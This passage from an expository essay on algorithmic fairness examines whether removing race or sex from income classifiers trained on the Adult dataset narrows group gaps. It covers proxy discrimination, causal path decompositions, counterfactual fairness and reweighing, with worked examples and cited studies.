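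With the full set of features, the weight for being a woman was −0.86. This is enough to lower a score of 50% to 30%, so any woman who scored between 30% and 50% would have passed the cutoff without it. These women made up 6.9% of the records and about 14% of all women. Setting this weight to zero would therefore reduce the gap between men and women by about 14 points, even without retraining the model.

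### Adult with and without race

Few studies have directly tested what happens on Adult when race is removed. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) did so in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, a paper about choosing among classifiers while they are in use. They trained 18 classifiers on 29,305 Adult records and tested them on the other 19,537. Two of the classifiers were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Both received sex as an input, but only one received race.

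The model's accuracy was 87.49% with race and 87.47% without it, and its demographic parity gap between white and non-white people was 9.92 points with race and 9.46 without. The difference in accuracy amounts to about four people in the test data, and the difference in the gap is equivalent to changing the predictions for about 13 of the 2,850 non-white people. These figures come from a single split of the records, and another split might well give a different result, perhaps even in the other direction.

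The choice of model affected the gap more. Without race, a random forest had a gap of 7.45 points and a small decision tree had a gap of 6.23, though both were less accurate than the boosted trees. Switching from the boosted trees to the small tree reduced the gap seven times as much as removing race did.

If leaving out race removes roughly γ(1 − R²), as the omitted-variable formula suggests, a change of 0.46 points could mean that race has almost no effect once the other features are included, or that it has a large effect which those features almost fully restore. The second explanation would require very strong proxies for race, which Adult doesn't seem to have. Even if the other features accounted for half of the variation in race, the implied effect of race would be only about 0.9 points. More likely, the race column adds little to the other features. This applies to the merged non-white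 group, however, and the effect for Black people alone could be larger.

The model does use race when race helps predict the training labels. For another version, Kher and colleagues relabelled 40% of the non-white high earners in the training data as low earners. The race-aware model trained on these labels had a gap of 17.81 points, nearly twice as large, while its accuracy on the test data fell by only 0.26 points. They did not train a race-blind model on the same labels. With proxies as weak as those in Adult, such a model would probably have reproduced only part of the added discrimination. Training one would show what removing race does when the labels are known to be biased against one group.

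The same paper includes five other datasets, with the same pair of models for each.

| Dataset and prediction | Attribute | Gap with the attribute | Gap without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | Race, two groups | 9.92 | 9.46 | 87.49% | 87.47% |
| ACSIncome, California: high income | Race, five groups | 40.51 | 35.33 | 82.20% | 82.22% |
| COMPAS: reoffending | Race, two groups | 23.00 | 22.20 | 66.95% | 66.48% |
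| Coupon: accepting a coupon | Sex | 5.53 | 4.04 | 74.24% | 73.93% |
| Credit: failing to repay | Sex | 0.72 | 0.93 | 81.88% | 81.84% |
| Bank: opening a term deposit | Marital status | 2.24 | 2.52 | 91.74% | 91.90% |

Removing the attribute reduced the gap in four datasets and slightly increased it in two. Accuracy never changed by more than half a point. The gap fell most, by 5.2 points, in ACSIncome, the newer census task, with no loss of accuracy.

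ACSIncome differs from Adult in ways that could explain why race matters more there. The gap in the table is the largest difference between any two of five groups, one of which is Hispanic, so it doesn't average a large disparity with a small one. About 41% of people in ACSIncome are high earners, compared with 24% in Adult, so more people are probably near the cutoff. Höltgen and Oliver, who compared only white and Black people, also found that leaving out race reduced the gap substantially in newer census data, by around 20% in predictions of both income and employment, with almost no loss of accuracy. In Adult, the reduction was about 5%.

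Results from public policy are just as mixed. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested removing a protected attribute in four settings. Removal made the models somewhat fairer in school crowdfunding and student outcomes, although it moderately reduced precision in the latter. It had no effect in housing safety. In a project on the mental health of jail inmates, removing race made the models somewhat less fair on average, possibly because a model with access to race can learn patterns specific to a smaller group and so make better predictions for its members.

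### Sex and the red-lining effect

The belief that removing a protected attribute doesn't work owes much to experiments with sex on Adult. Toon Calders and Verwer gave an early demonstration in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010). According to a summary by Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012), a classifier that received sex widened the 19-point gap between men and women in the data to about 34 points in its predictions. After Calders and Verwer removed sex, the gap was still 28 points.

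A classifier can still discriminate by race when race is left out of its data. Calders and Verwer called this the red-lining effect, after the historical practice of drawing red lines on maps around neighbourhoods with many minority residents. A lender that refuses credit inside the lines can exclude a group without recording anyone's race.

The experiment supports the main claim, that a model without a protected attribute can still treat the groups very differently. But removing sex did reduce the gap by 6 points, and much of the remaining gap is due to the type of classifier. Naive Bayes treats every feature as independent evidence about income. In Adult, "married" and "husband" describe largely the same fact, but naive Bayes counts them as two separate reasons to predict a high income, and counts being male as a third if sex is included.

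Kamishima and colleagues instead suggest that the gap widens because classifiers tend to ignore rare patterns, such as those of high-earning women. Their later results fit the double-counting explanation better. For their 2017 paper, they trained three types of model on the same 15,696 Adult records, leaving out sex. The gap between men and women was 34.8 points for naive Bayes, 17.2 for logistic regression and 16.0 for a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary. Naive Bayes also predicted a high income for 32% of people, when only about 24% had one.

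With other classifiers, removing sex from Adult changes very little. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011), Kamiran and Calders found a gap between men and women of 16.48 points for a decision tree that received sex and 16.65 points for one that didn't. *Learning to Ignore* (2021) also trained one model with sex and one without, and both had an accuracy of 85%, with gaps of 16 and 17 points. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) repeated the comparison with several algorithms and ten splits of the data, and again accuracy and the disparity between men and women stayed almost the same.

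The Adult result for sex does not hold on every dataset. Kamiran and Calders ran the same test on the 2001 Dutch census, where the task was to predict whether someone had a prestigious occupation. Removing sex cut the gap almost in half, from 34.91 points to 17.92. They still describe their results as a clear confirmation of the red-lining effect, which is fair in that a gap remained in every dataset.

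The contrast is even stronger in the newer census data, where Höltgen and Oliver found that leaving out sex reduced the gap in logistic regression's income predictions by about 80%. One likely reason is that Adult has separate values for husbands and wives, while the 2018 American Community Survey gives spouses of either sex the same value. A model trained on Adult without the sex column can still identify most married people's sex from these values, which a model trained on the newer data cannot do.

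*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* suggests that the gap on Adult is unchanged because the algorithm reconstructs sex from the other variables. This is possible, since the counts of husbands and wives imply that the relationship column alone accounts for at least 38% of the variation in sex. By the same calculation, being "Unmarried" accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who is Black, so the explanation is much less plausible for race.

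However, an unchanged gap is not by itself evidence of reconstruction. In the formula, the gap also stays the same if γ is close to zero, because the column then adds little to the prediction. Men and women in Adult differ in marital status, occupation and hours of work, all of which help to predict income. These differences could produce a large gap even if the model did not use them as proxies for sex. Finding out whether it does requires examining how the model calculates its predictions.

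### Proxy use inside a model

Anupam Datta and his co-authors developed a method for this in two companion papers. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) begins with a bank that decides on loans using zip codes, some mostly white and others mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the mostly white zip codes, it is using location as a proxy for race. If it lends in one zip code of each kind, it still uses location, but its rule is uncorrelated with race, so this is not proxy use.

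In a third version of the bank, the use of race is harder to detect. The bank offers loans to people in the mostly white zip codes and to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. Including the second group leaves the offers with no overall association with race. Someone who compared only the approval rates would find nothing wrong, even though one step of the rule still separates applicants by race.

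The method therefore tests the intermediate steps of a model as well as its final output. In a decision tree, a step can be a single question, such as whether a person is older than 31, or a whole branch. Two quantities determine whether a step counts as proxy use:

- **Association** measures how closely the result of the step matches the protected attribute, from 0 to 1. It has to work in both directions, so that each could be predicted from the other. Otherwise any large set of features would count as a proxy, because together they can usually predict almost any attribute.
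- **Influence** measures how much the step affects the model's output. The researchers pick two people at random, give the first person the second person's result for that step, and leave everything else unchanged. The influence is the probability that this changes the first person's prediction.

A step is a concern if both quantities exceed chosen thresholds. People then have to judge whether the use is acceptable. For example, a lender's question about unemployment may be associated with sex but still be reasonable.

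*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses marital status as the protected attribute. In its scenario, a financial company wants to find high-income customers without using that information. The researchers trained a decision tree on Adult without the marital-status column and found a strong proxy based on relationship, which records much of the same information in finer detail. They then removed relationship too and retrained the tree.

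The new tree's predictions had only a low association with marital status overall, but the method found a new proxy inside the tree. It combined three conditions: an age of 31 or less, one of the two sexes, and a capital loss of no more than $1,882.50. Its association and influence were both 0.1. An influence of 0.1 means that swapping the result of this step between two random people would change the first person's prediction about one time in ten. None of the three conditions involves family life, but two use other protected attributes, age and sex, which the researchers had left in the data.

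This is direct evidence that a model can form a new proxy after a developer removes the obvious one. But an association of 0.1 is too weak to identify married people reliably, and the example comes from one tree. A decision tree chooses the questions that best separate high earners from low earners, and some combinations of those questions also happen to separate married people from unmarried people. The example therefore doesn't show that the algorithm was selecting for marital status.

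The companion paper repeats the exercise with sex as the protected attribute. After the researchers removed the sex column, the tree split first on the relationship column, a close proxy for sex. This is more direct evidence that the model reconstructs sex from other columns than an unchanged gap is. There is no matching analysis for race on Adult.

The paper does apply the method to race in a dataset of promotion exams taken by 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The exams led to a US Supreme Court case. The promotion rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while its separate parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. The overall result therefore hid some of the racial disparity within each rank, as in the third version of the bank, although the differences and the dataset are both small.

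### Dropping the proxies as well

A developer might also remove the proxies, which in the invented town means removing the degree column. The model then has no information about anyone and gives all 1,000 people the same score, 28.8%. The racial gap in scores disappears, but the model can no longer distinguish people with degrees, nearly half of whom have high incomes, from people without them, fewer than a fifth of whom do. The average error for Black workers also grows, from 7.8 points to 12.8, because the score no longer reflects their lower rate of degrees.

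Adult has more features, so the loss is more gradual. Kamiran and Calders removed sex and then the columns most strongly correlated with it, one after another. Each removal typically lowered both the gap and the accuracy. They used this as a baseline for methods that adjust the training data to reduce the gap, and almost all of those methods gave a better combination of accuracy and equality. Deleting a column is crude because it also discards information about income that has nothing to do with the protected attribute.

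How much accuracy is lost by removing a proxy depends on whether another column contains the same information. Removing the relationship column loses little, as Mukhopadhyay's small tree showed, but hours of work are a harder case. *Fairness-Aware Learning with Prejudice Free Representations* (2020) proposes an automatic search for features that carry information about a protected attribute, with an adjustable threshold for how many to remove. On Adult, at a threshold of 0.70, the search flagged weekly hours as a proxy for sex. The paper treats this as a success, since few people would have suspected a numerical column. But someone who works more hours usually earns more for that reason alone, and removing the column excludes this information from everyone's prediction. The paper accepts such losses and argues that developers should first make the groups' rates of favourable predictions nearly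 equal, then improve accuracy using only the remaining features.

To avoid discarding whole columns, Datta and colleagues replaced small parts of the tree with constants until no step exceeded both thresholds. Most of the tree stayed the same, whereas removing age, sex and capital loss to eliminate the new proxy for marital status could have weakened the model considerably. In the version that protects sex, the repaired tree still contained the question about relationship, but that question had much less influence because the procedure had replaced a later question about education with a constant.

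To measure how much such repairs change a model's predictions, they inserted an artificial proxy for alcohol use into decision trees that predicted students' grades, then removed it. The share of predictions that stayed the same fell in proportion to the proxy's influence. Some of the changes may have been improvements, because the new predictions were compared with the model's earlier ones rather than with the students' real grades.

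## How much of the racial gap education and work account for

In the invented town, 6 of the 6.3 points in the race-blind gap came from the difference in degrees. Whether those 6 points count as discrimination depends on facts that aren't in the model. If degree holders do better work, an employer who pays them more may be holding everyone to the same standard. If the job doesn't need a degree, or if Black pupils never had a fair chance of getting one, the 6 points are much harder to justify. Statistics can separate the part of a gap that follows from differences in education or work from the part that remains, but they can't settle whether the first part is discrimination.

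### Explained and unexplained gaps

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, proposed a way to make this split. They start from a feature that the law or an expert accepts as a reason for different outcomes, such as hours of work. At each value e of the feature, they average the two groups' rates:

r(e) = ½ [P(high income | e, White) + P(high income | e, Black)].

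They treat r(e) as the rate that both groups would have had without bias. The explained gap is the difference that would remain if everyone with the same value had this rate:

explained gap = Σ [P(e | White) − P(e | Black)] × r(e).

The unexplained gap is the total gap minus this sum. In the town, the average rate is 45% for people with degrees and 15% for people without. The share with a degree is 20 points higher among White workers, and the share without one is 20 points lower, so the explained gap is 0.2 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.06, or 6 points. The other 10 of the 16 points are unexplained, which matches the 10-point advantage White workers have at each level of education.

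Using the overall rate at each level of education, as the race-blind model does, would give an explained gap of 6.3 points instead of 6, because it would count a degree's small effect as a proxy for race as a return to education.

The difference is larger in the paper's own example, a university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. 800 of the women apply to medicine, and 800 of the men apply to computer science. Medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, while computer science accepts 35% and 45%. Overall, 19% of women and 41% of men get in. The averaging method explains 12 of these 22 points and leaves 10, which is the advantage men have in each programme. Using each programme's overall acceptance rate instead (17% and 43%) would raise the explained part to 15.6 points and miss more than a third of the bias.

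A total gap can also point in the wrong direction. In one of their simulations, the university accepted women at a higher rate overall, although both programmes discriminated against them, because few women applied to the more competitive one. The reverse happened at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but within departments there was a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

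Averaging the two groups' rates assumes that a decision-maker scores everyone on merit, then adds a fixed amount for one group and subtracts the same amount for the other. Under that assumption, the fair rate is about halfway between the two observed rates. If employers instead treat White workers correctly and penalise Black workers, the White rate would be the fair one.

The same problem arises in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard method for studying wage gaps, in which the analyst chooses one group's rates as the reference. The 2011 formula averages the two possible answers. In the town, both answers are 6 points because a degree raises the high-income rate of either group by 30 points. If a degree raised the rate by only 10 points for Black workers, the explained gap would be 6 points using White workers' rates, 2 using Black workers' rates, and 4 on average.

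The choice of reference group can even reverse the conclusion. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compares the death rates of men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the men's death rate was 3.5 points higher. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 of these points. With men as the reference, the explained part was −0.7, which would mean the men arrived in slightly better condition, though it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a large pretrained neural network, although most of these reversals were not statistically significant. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts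 to report both versions, since averaging two figures with opposite signs hides the disagreement.

### Results for sex, and an estimate for race

Žliobaitė and her co-authors tested their method on 15,696 Adult records, with sex as the protected attribute. They treated each of the other features in turn as the explanation for the income gap between men and women.

| Explanatory feature | How much of the gap between men and women it explains |
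|---|---|
| relationship, marital-status | A large part |
| hours-per-week, age | Some |
| workclass, education, occupation, capital-loss, native-country | Little |
| race | None |

The result for relationship shows why someone has to approve the explanatory features first. "Husband" and "wife" explain much of the gap largely because they record sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the decision about such features to lawyers, but regard hours of work as a perfectly valid reason for different incomes. Women in Adult work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. (The same table gives average incomes of $10,900 and $30,400, which must be a mistake. Adult doesn't record amounts of income, and the figures match the two base rates.)

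The result for occupation is harder to interpret. The paper first lists occupation as only weakly related to sex, then leaves it out of a later analysis because its correlation with sex is exceptionally high. The mutual information scores support the second description. Men and women could still have a similar mix of well-paid and badly paid occupations, in which case occupation would explain little.

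With enough explanatory features used at once, almost every person has a unique combination, so there is nobody of the other sex to compare them with and no gap to measure. The 2011 paper instead automatically sorted people with similar features into 5 to 16 groups. A decision tree trained on the original data still had an unexplained gap between men and women within these groups.

They didn't repeat the analysis for race, but we can make a rough estimate from the schooling distance of 0.119 that Zhou and Mareček measured between Black and White workers. The gap that education explains equals this distance multiplied by the difference in high-income rates between the levels of schooling where White workers are overrepresented and those where Black workers are. If that difference were 30 points, education would explain about 3.6 of the roughly 13 points between the White and Black base rates.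 Even if it were 50 points, education would explain only about 6. Education alone therefore probably explains less than half of the gap.

### From features to causal paths

These calculations describe how incomes differ but don't identify the cause. Causal methods add a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which others. In a simple graph for Adult, race points to education, work class, occupation and income. Education points to work class, occupation and income, and work class and occupation each point to income. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) uses a similar but larger graph to generate artificial data with Adult's columns, and adds direct arrows from race and sex to income to simulate structural unfairness.

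A direct effect is the influence of race on income that bypasses every other feature in the graph, for example when an employer pays a Black worker less than a White colleague in the same job. An indirect effect passes through mediators, features that race influences and that influence income.

To define them exactly, let Y(a, M(b)) be a person's outcome if their race were a, but their mediators had the values they would have had if their race were b. With E for the average,

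direct effect = E[Y(White, M(Black))] − E[Y(Black, M(Black))],

indirect effect = E[Y(White, M(White))] − E[Y(White, M(Black))].

The first line gives the effect of changing race to White while keeping education and work as they would be for a Black person. The second gives the effect of changing education and work while keeping race at White. The two effects add up to the total effect of race.

The degree is the only mediator in the town. If 20% of people had degrees but everyone had the White rates of high income, 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26% would have high incomes. The direct effect is 26% minus 16%, or 10 points, and the indirect effect is 32% minus 26%, or 6 points. These equal the unexplained and explained gaps, but they are causal effects only if the graph includes every common cause. Family wealth might both pay for a degree and help someone get a well-paid job, so omitting it would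 make the degree's effect on income look larger than it is.

A path-specific effect measures the influence of race on income along only the causal paths an analyst selects. Someone might accept the influence of education on income but object if employers steer Black workers into lower-paid occupations. To measure the effect through occupation, an analyst would calculate the outcome with race set to White on the arrow from race to occupation and to Black on every other arrow from race, then compare it with the outcome when race is set to Black on all of them.

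Counterfactual fairness is a condition on a model's predictions. Matt Kusner and co-authors introduced it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction Ŷ for a person with features x and race a meets the condition if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

for every prediction y and every other race a′. Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if their race had been a′ and everything that race influences had changed accordingly. A race-blind model can fail this test. In the town, a different race would have changed some people's chance of a degree, and with it their score.

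*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) explains that a model is guaranteed to be counterfactually fair if it uses only features that race doesn't influence, directly or through other features. In the graph above, this would exclude education, work class and occupation. An Adult model would have to rely on features such as age and sex, and would lose most of the information that helps it predict income.

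### The racial gap in Adult, path by path

Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, used a causal decomposition to divide the 10.4-point gap between White and non-white people in Adult into three parts.

| Part of the gap | Features involved | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 1.5 points |
| Indirect | Education, work class, occupation, capital gains, capital losses, hours | 3.2 points |
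| Spurious | Age, sex, marital status | 5.7 points |

Education and work account for about 31% of the gap, and only 14% is direct. The small direct share fits Kher and colleagues' finding that removing race barely changed a model's predictions. Both results are for all non-white people merged into one group.

"Spurious" is a technical term for an association between race and income that doesn't come from race affecting income, directly or indirectly. Spurious association makes up more than half of the gap only because Kohankhaki and colleagues assume that race doesn't influence marital status. If poverty, imprisonment or early death makes marriage less common in some racial groups, part of the 5.7 points belongs in the indirect effect. The same assumption is easier to defend for age and sex, since race doesn't determine either, although the racial groups in a sample of workers can still differ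 in both.

The same study sorted people by the estimated size of the direct effect. White people with an estimated advantage of more than 5 points often had bachelor's degrees and managerial jobs. An income classifier was correct for 74% of the people in this group, compared with 87% overall, which the researchers see as a possible sign of racial bias. A simpler explanation is that many of these people have incomes near $50,000, where predictions are hardest and any influence can most easily change the outcome. The published percentages suggest that the group contains only about 50 non-white people.

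A small total gap can hide a larger direct effect of race. In mortgage applications from Washington State in 2016, the acceptance rates of Asian and non-Asian applicants differed by only 0.5 percentage points. Kohankhaki and colleagues estimated a direct effect of 3 points in favour of non-Asian applicants, mostly offset by differences in income, loan size and other features.

The proportions can also be quite different. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) analysed mortgage denials in New York State in 2022 and divided a racial gap of 7.9 points into a direct effect of 1.9 points and an indirect effect of 6.1, with rounding. The largest indirect paths ran through the debt-to-income ratio (2.4 points), credit score (1.6) and income (1.4). A lender can observe all three, so it could defend most of this gap as a response to financial risk, even if that risk reflects earlier discrimination.

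### Which features may carry influence

A decomposition measures how much each path contributes to the gap but doesn't determine which paths are acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposed two ways to decide.

Under the "skeptic viewpoint", every path from race to a prediction is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable, a feature through which people accept the influence of race. If education is the only resolving variable in the Adult graph, the path from race through education to occupation and then to the prediction is acceptable, but the path that runs directly from race to occupation is not. In the Berkeley admissions example, department choice would be a resolving variable for someone who thinks applicants chose freely.

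Under the "benevolent viewpoint," every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues use "proxy" for a feature that race influences and that people have decided should not affect the prediction, such as a name or the language spoken at home. This is narrower than the statistical meaning, so education can help predict race and still be a legitimate resolving variable.

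The two viewpoints differ on features that neither list mentions. If nobody has made a decision about work class, for example, a skeptic would reject influence through it, while someone with the benevolent viewpoint would allow it. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) is closer to the skeptic's position because it requires the effect along each path to be zero unless the path belongs to a "business necessity" set.

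The framework gives another reason why deleting a column may not work. Suppose P is a proxy and another feature X equals βP plus unrelated influences. If P is deleted, X still contains βP. A model that receives both columns can use X − βP, which removes the proxy's influence and keeps the rest of X. In the same linear setting, a model generally needs race as an input to remove only the influence of race that doesn't pass through a resolving variable. Without race, the model also has to discard the influence that does pass through one, which people had accepted.

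### Path-specific experiments with sex

The best-known causal experiments on Adult concern sex. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, imagined a bank that uses predicted income to find reliable borrowers. In their causal graph, sex influences marital status, education, the work features and income. Marital status influences education, both influence the work features, and all three influence income. Age and nationality are background variables, and race doesn't appear.

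They objected to the direct effect of sex and to every path that starts with its effect on marital status, but accepted the other paths through education and work. The effect along the paths they objected to was an odds ratio of 3.16, meaning that a woman's odds of a high income would have been about three times as high if sex had affected her income and marital status as it does for a man. *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (2020) later estimated 3.716 for the corresponding paths in a similar graph.

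To remove the effect, Nabi and Shpitser trained a model that matched the data as closely as possible while keeping the odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, lower than the 76% or so achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. It fell because the corrected model ignored each person's actual marital status, education and work, and averaged over the values that people of the same age, nationality and sex might have. Dropping sex from the model instead kept accuracy at 82% but, in their view, did not remove the discrimination.

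In a second experiment, they predicted reoffending with the COMPAS data, treating the direct effect of race as unfair and the effect through prior convictions as fair. Correcting the model reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race reduced it to 64.0%. The correction reduced accuracy less than in the first experiment because it only had to remove the direct effect, which was fairly small (an odds ratio of 1.3).

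Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, corrected the Adult model in a way that discards less information. They kept nearly the same graph and the same unfair paths, but adjusted each person's features instead of averaging over them. In a simple linear version, the method subtracts the effect of being female from a measure of marital status and keeps whatever is particular to the person. It then recalculates education and work from the adjusted value before predicting income.

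Accuracy without the correction was about 83% for most of the training. With it, accuracy was 81.7% after 5,000 training steps, 80.2% after 8,000 and 79.4% after 15,000. The 81.7% figure is too high because the part of marital status that was supposed to be personal still depended strongly on sex. Chiappa and Gillam then added a penalty that reduced this dependence, so the later figures of about 80% are a fairer estimate. They suggest that the correction lowers accuracy by around 3 points, instead of Nabi and Shpitser's 10. However, the method was unstable, and after 20,000 steps accuracy had fallen to 74.0%, about the same as a model that had learned nothing useful.

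Neither experiment shows how much a similar correction for race would reduce accuracy. The disputed paths for sex run through marital status, one of the strongest predictors of income in Adult. A correction for race that accepted education and work as resolving variables would have to remove only the direct effect, which Kohankhaki and colleagues estimated at 1.5 points. It would probably reduce accuracy much less than correcting for sex did. If the correction also had to remove the effects through education and occupation, the loss of accuracy could be considerable.

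### Different graphs, different answers

All of these results depend on the graph, and researchers have drawn very different graphs for the same columns. *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder* (2023) summarises an analysis of Adult by Lu Zhang and co-authors, who estimated the direct effect of sex on income at 2.5 points and the indirect effect through marital status at 17.5. They concluded that there was no direct discrimination but substantial indirect discrimination.

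*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) reached nearly the opposite result with a revised version of the dataset. It attributed about 16 points of a total gap of about 19 to the direct effect of sex. Its graph treated hours of work as a mediator and education as a confounder, a variable that influences both sex and income. The graph left out marital status, so any effect of sex that passes through marital status counts as direct. Treating education as a confounder is also odd, because education doesn't influence a person's sex.

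*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) used a graph with only education and occupation as features. In that graph, the income gap between men and women came mainly from differences in occupation among people with the same education. The calculations in all three analyses may be correct. Their results disagree because each analysis calls an effect "direct" when it does not pass through the features in its own graph, and the graphs include different features.

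Kilbertus and colleagues proved that data cannot always show which graph is right. In one of their two examples, race influences a feature, which then influences the outcome. In the other, race influences the outcome, the outcome influences a second feature, and the first feature is the sum of race and the second feature. If the numbers balance precisely, both examples produce exactly the same data and the same best predictions. Yet if the first feature is a resolving variable, those predictions are acceptable in one example and discriminatory in the other. With more typical data, statistical tests can rule out some graphs, but usually several remain.

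*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) tries to account for this uncertainty on Adult by repeatedly resampling the data and using an algorithm to infer a graph each time. Because the algorithm could assign high confidence to unrealistic arrows, the researchers also ran a version where age, race, sex and native country had to come before education, work and marital status. With this restriction, they found strong evidence of counterfactual unfairness towards women. They did not test for unfairness by race.

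*Causal Humility* (2026) compares several graph-inference algorithms on Adult, with race among the attributes of interest. Depending on the algorithm, the same explanation for unfairness can appear, disappear or remain unresolved. The paper treats this disagreement as a limit on what an analyst can claim. That seems right for Adult, although agreement would not prove much, since the algorithms all lack the same variables.

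Another response is to calculate a range of possible effects instead of a single figure. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) did this for COMPAS scores and placed the direct effect of age between −0.0043 and 0.0983. Because the range includes zero, it does not settle whether age has a direct effect, but it shows uncertainty that a single estimate would leave out.

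Nabi and Shpitser suggest ranges too, for effects that the data can't determine. They also suggest collecting the missing variables, or measuring a larger set of paths that includes the disputed one. They reject deleting arrows from the graph to make a calculation possible, because a model that is fair in the altered graph may not be fair in reality.

### Unequal access to education

Labelling part of a gap "explained" can hide discrimination that happened earlier. If the town's schools had excluded Black pupils, the 6 explained points would result from racial discrimination, even if every employer rewarded degrees equally. *Causal Humility* lists unequal access to education and jobs, inherited wealth and institutional exclusion among the influences that Adult doesn't record.

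In their 2011 method, Žliobaitė and her co-authors assume that all the unacceptable discrimination in the historical data is direct, so none of it reached the outcome through the explanatory feature. This is plausible for a university whose applicants choose a programme freely, but much less so for the schooling of Black Americans who were working in 1994, many of whom had grown up under legal segregation.

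Excluding the explained gap makes sense when there is a single decision-maker to assess. An employer who rewards education equally is not responsible for how schools treated people, so a measure of the employer's own conduct should leave that out. But incomes in the Adult dataset are the combined result of schools, employers, families and markets, so it is unclear whose conduct the unexplained gap would measure.

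*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) divides a racial wage gap using childhood circumstances and test scores. It interprets part of the result as how much the gap would shrink if childhood circumstances were equalised across racial groups. Read this way, the explained part shows how much a policy might achieve, without implying that the difference is acceptable.

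The town example can be read the same way. If 40% of Black workers had degrees and the share with high incomes at each education level stayed the same, 22% of Black workers would have high incomes, up from 16%, and the gap would fall from 16 percentage points to 10. This forecast holds only if degrees cause the higher incomes and employers keep rewarding degrees as much when more people have them.

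### Whether race can be a cause

The direct effect of race is the difference between a person's outcome and what it would have been if they had belonged to another race. Researchers can't measure it with a randomized experiment because nobody can assign race at random. Kilbertus and colleagues call interventions on race "notoriously difficult to conceptualize", especially for individuals.

Some philosophers go further and deny that the comparison makes sense, because they think race can't change while the rest of a person's life stays the same. In their view, being Black in the United States has partly consisted of how schools, landlords and employers treat a person, and of a family history shaped by earlier treatment. An analyst who changes race while holding education, neighbourhood and job fixed has therefore removed much of what race is. It may also be wrong to draw race as one point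 in the graph with arrows to schooling and work, if unequal schooling and work are part of what makes race a social category.

One reply is to vary only the signal of race that a decision-maker sees, which avoids the question of what it would mean to change an applicant's race. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this by sending employers identical résumés with names that sounded either white or African American. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend the same approach for algorithms, asking how a prediction would change if a proxy such as a name changed.

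Changing applicants' names works well as a test of hiring, but not for Adult, which has no names and no individual decisions. A test of a model could change Adult's native-country column instead, but this would reveal little about the treatment of Black workers, most of whom have the United States as their native country.

A second reply is to keep race fixed and imagine changing something else, such as schooling or childhood poverty. The wage-gap decomposition above takes this approach, which doesn't require imagining the same person with a different race. It can show how much of a gap a policy might close, but not how much of the rest is due to discrimination.

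Someone who finds neither reply convincing can still use the descriptive split. We can say that White and Black workers with the same education differ by 10 points without imagining a change of race. But this doesn't show that race caused the difference, which could partly reflect field of study, work experience, local wages or other things Adult doesn't record.

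## Using race to train or correct a classifier

A developer can shrink the racial gap in a model's predictions without establishing what caused it, but needs data on race to do so. Methods differ in when they use those data. An audit uses race after the model has made its predictions, to compare the groups. Reweighing and constrained training use race during training, and the finished model predicts without it. Separate cutoffs for each racial group use race at every prediction, so the organisation has to know each new applicant's race.

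An audit needs the least data, since a sample of people is enough, but the sample has to be fairly large. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 people at random from Adult to test the made-up classifier from the first section, whose demographic parity gap is 10 points. About 145 of them are non-white, and the measured gap would typically be off by about 3 points. The equal opportunity gap is much harder to measure because only about 22 of the 145 are high earners, so the typical error would be about 11 points, which is more than the gap itself. The auditor also has to wait for people's true incomes before measuring equal opportunity.

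### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing changes how much each training record counts. Kamiran and Calders give every record the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were independent. The bottom is the share that actually have it. Non-white high earners are rarer in Adult than independence would imply, so they get a weight above 1. With the base rates from the first section and an overall high-income rate of 23.9%, the four weights are:

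| Group | High earners | Low earners |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Non-white | 1.56 | 0.90 |

After weighting, 23.9% of each group are high earners. A learning algorithm then counts each mistake about a non-white high earner as 1.56 mistakes. For algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and delete others in the same proportions.

Reweighing the training data does very little to narrow the racial gap on Adult. When Kher and colleagues did this for their race-blind boosted trees, the gap between white and non-white people fell from 9.46 points to 8.58, and accuracy went from 87.47% to 87.45%.

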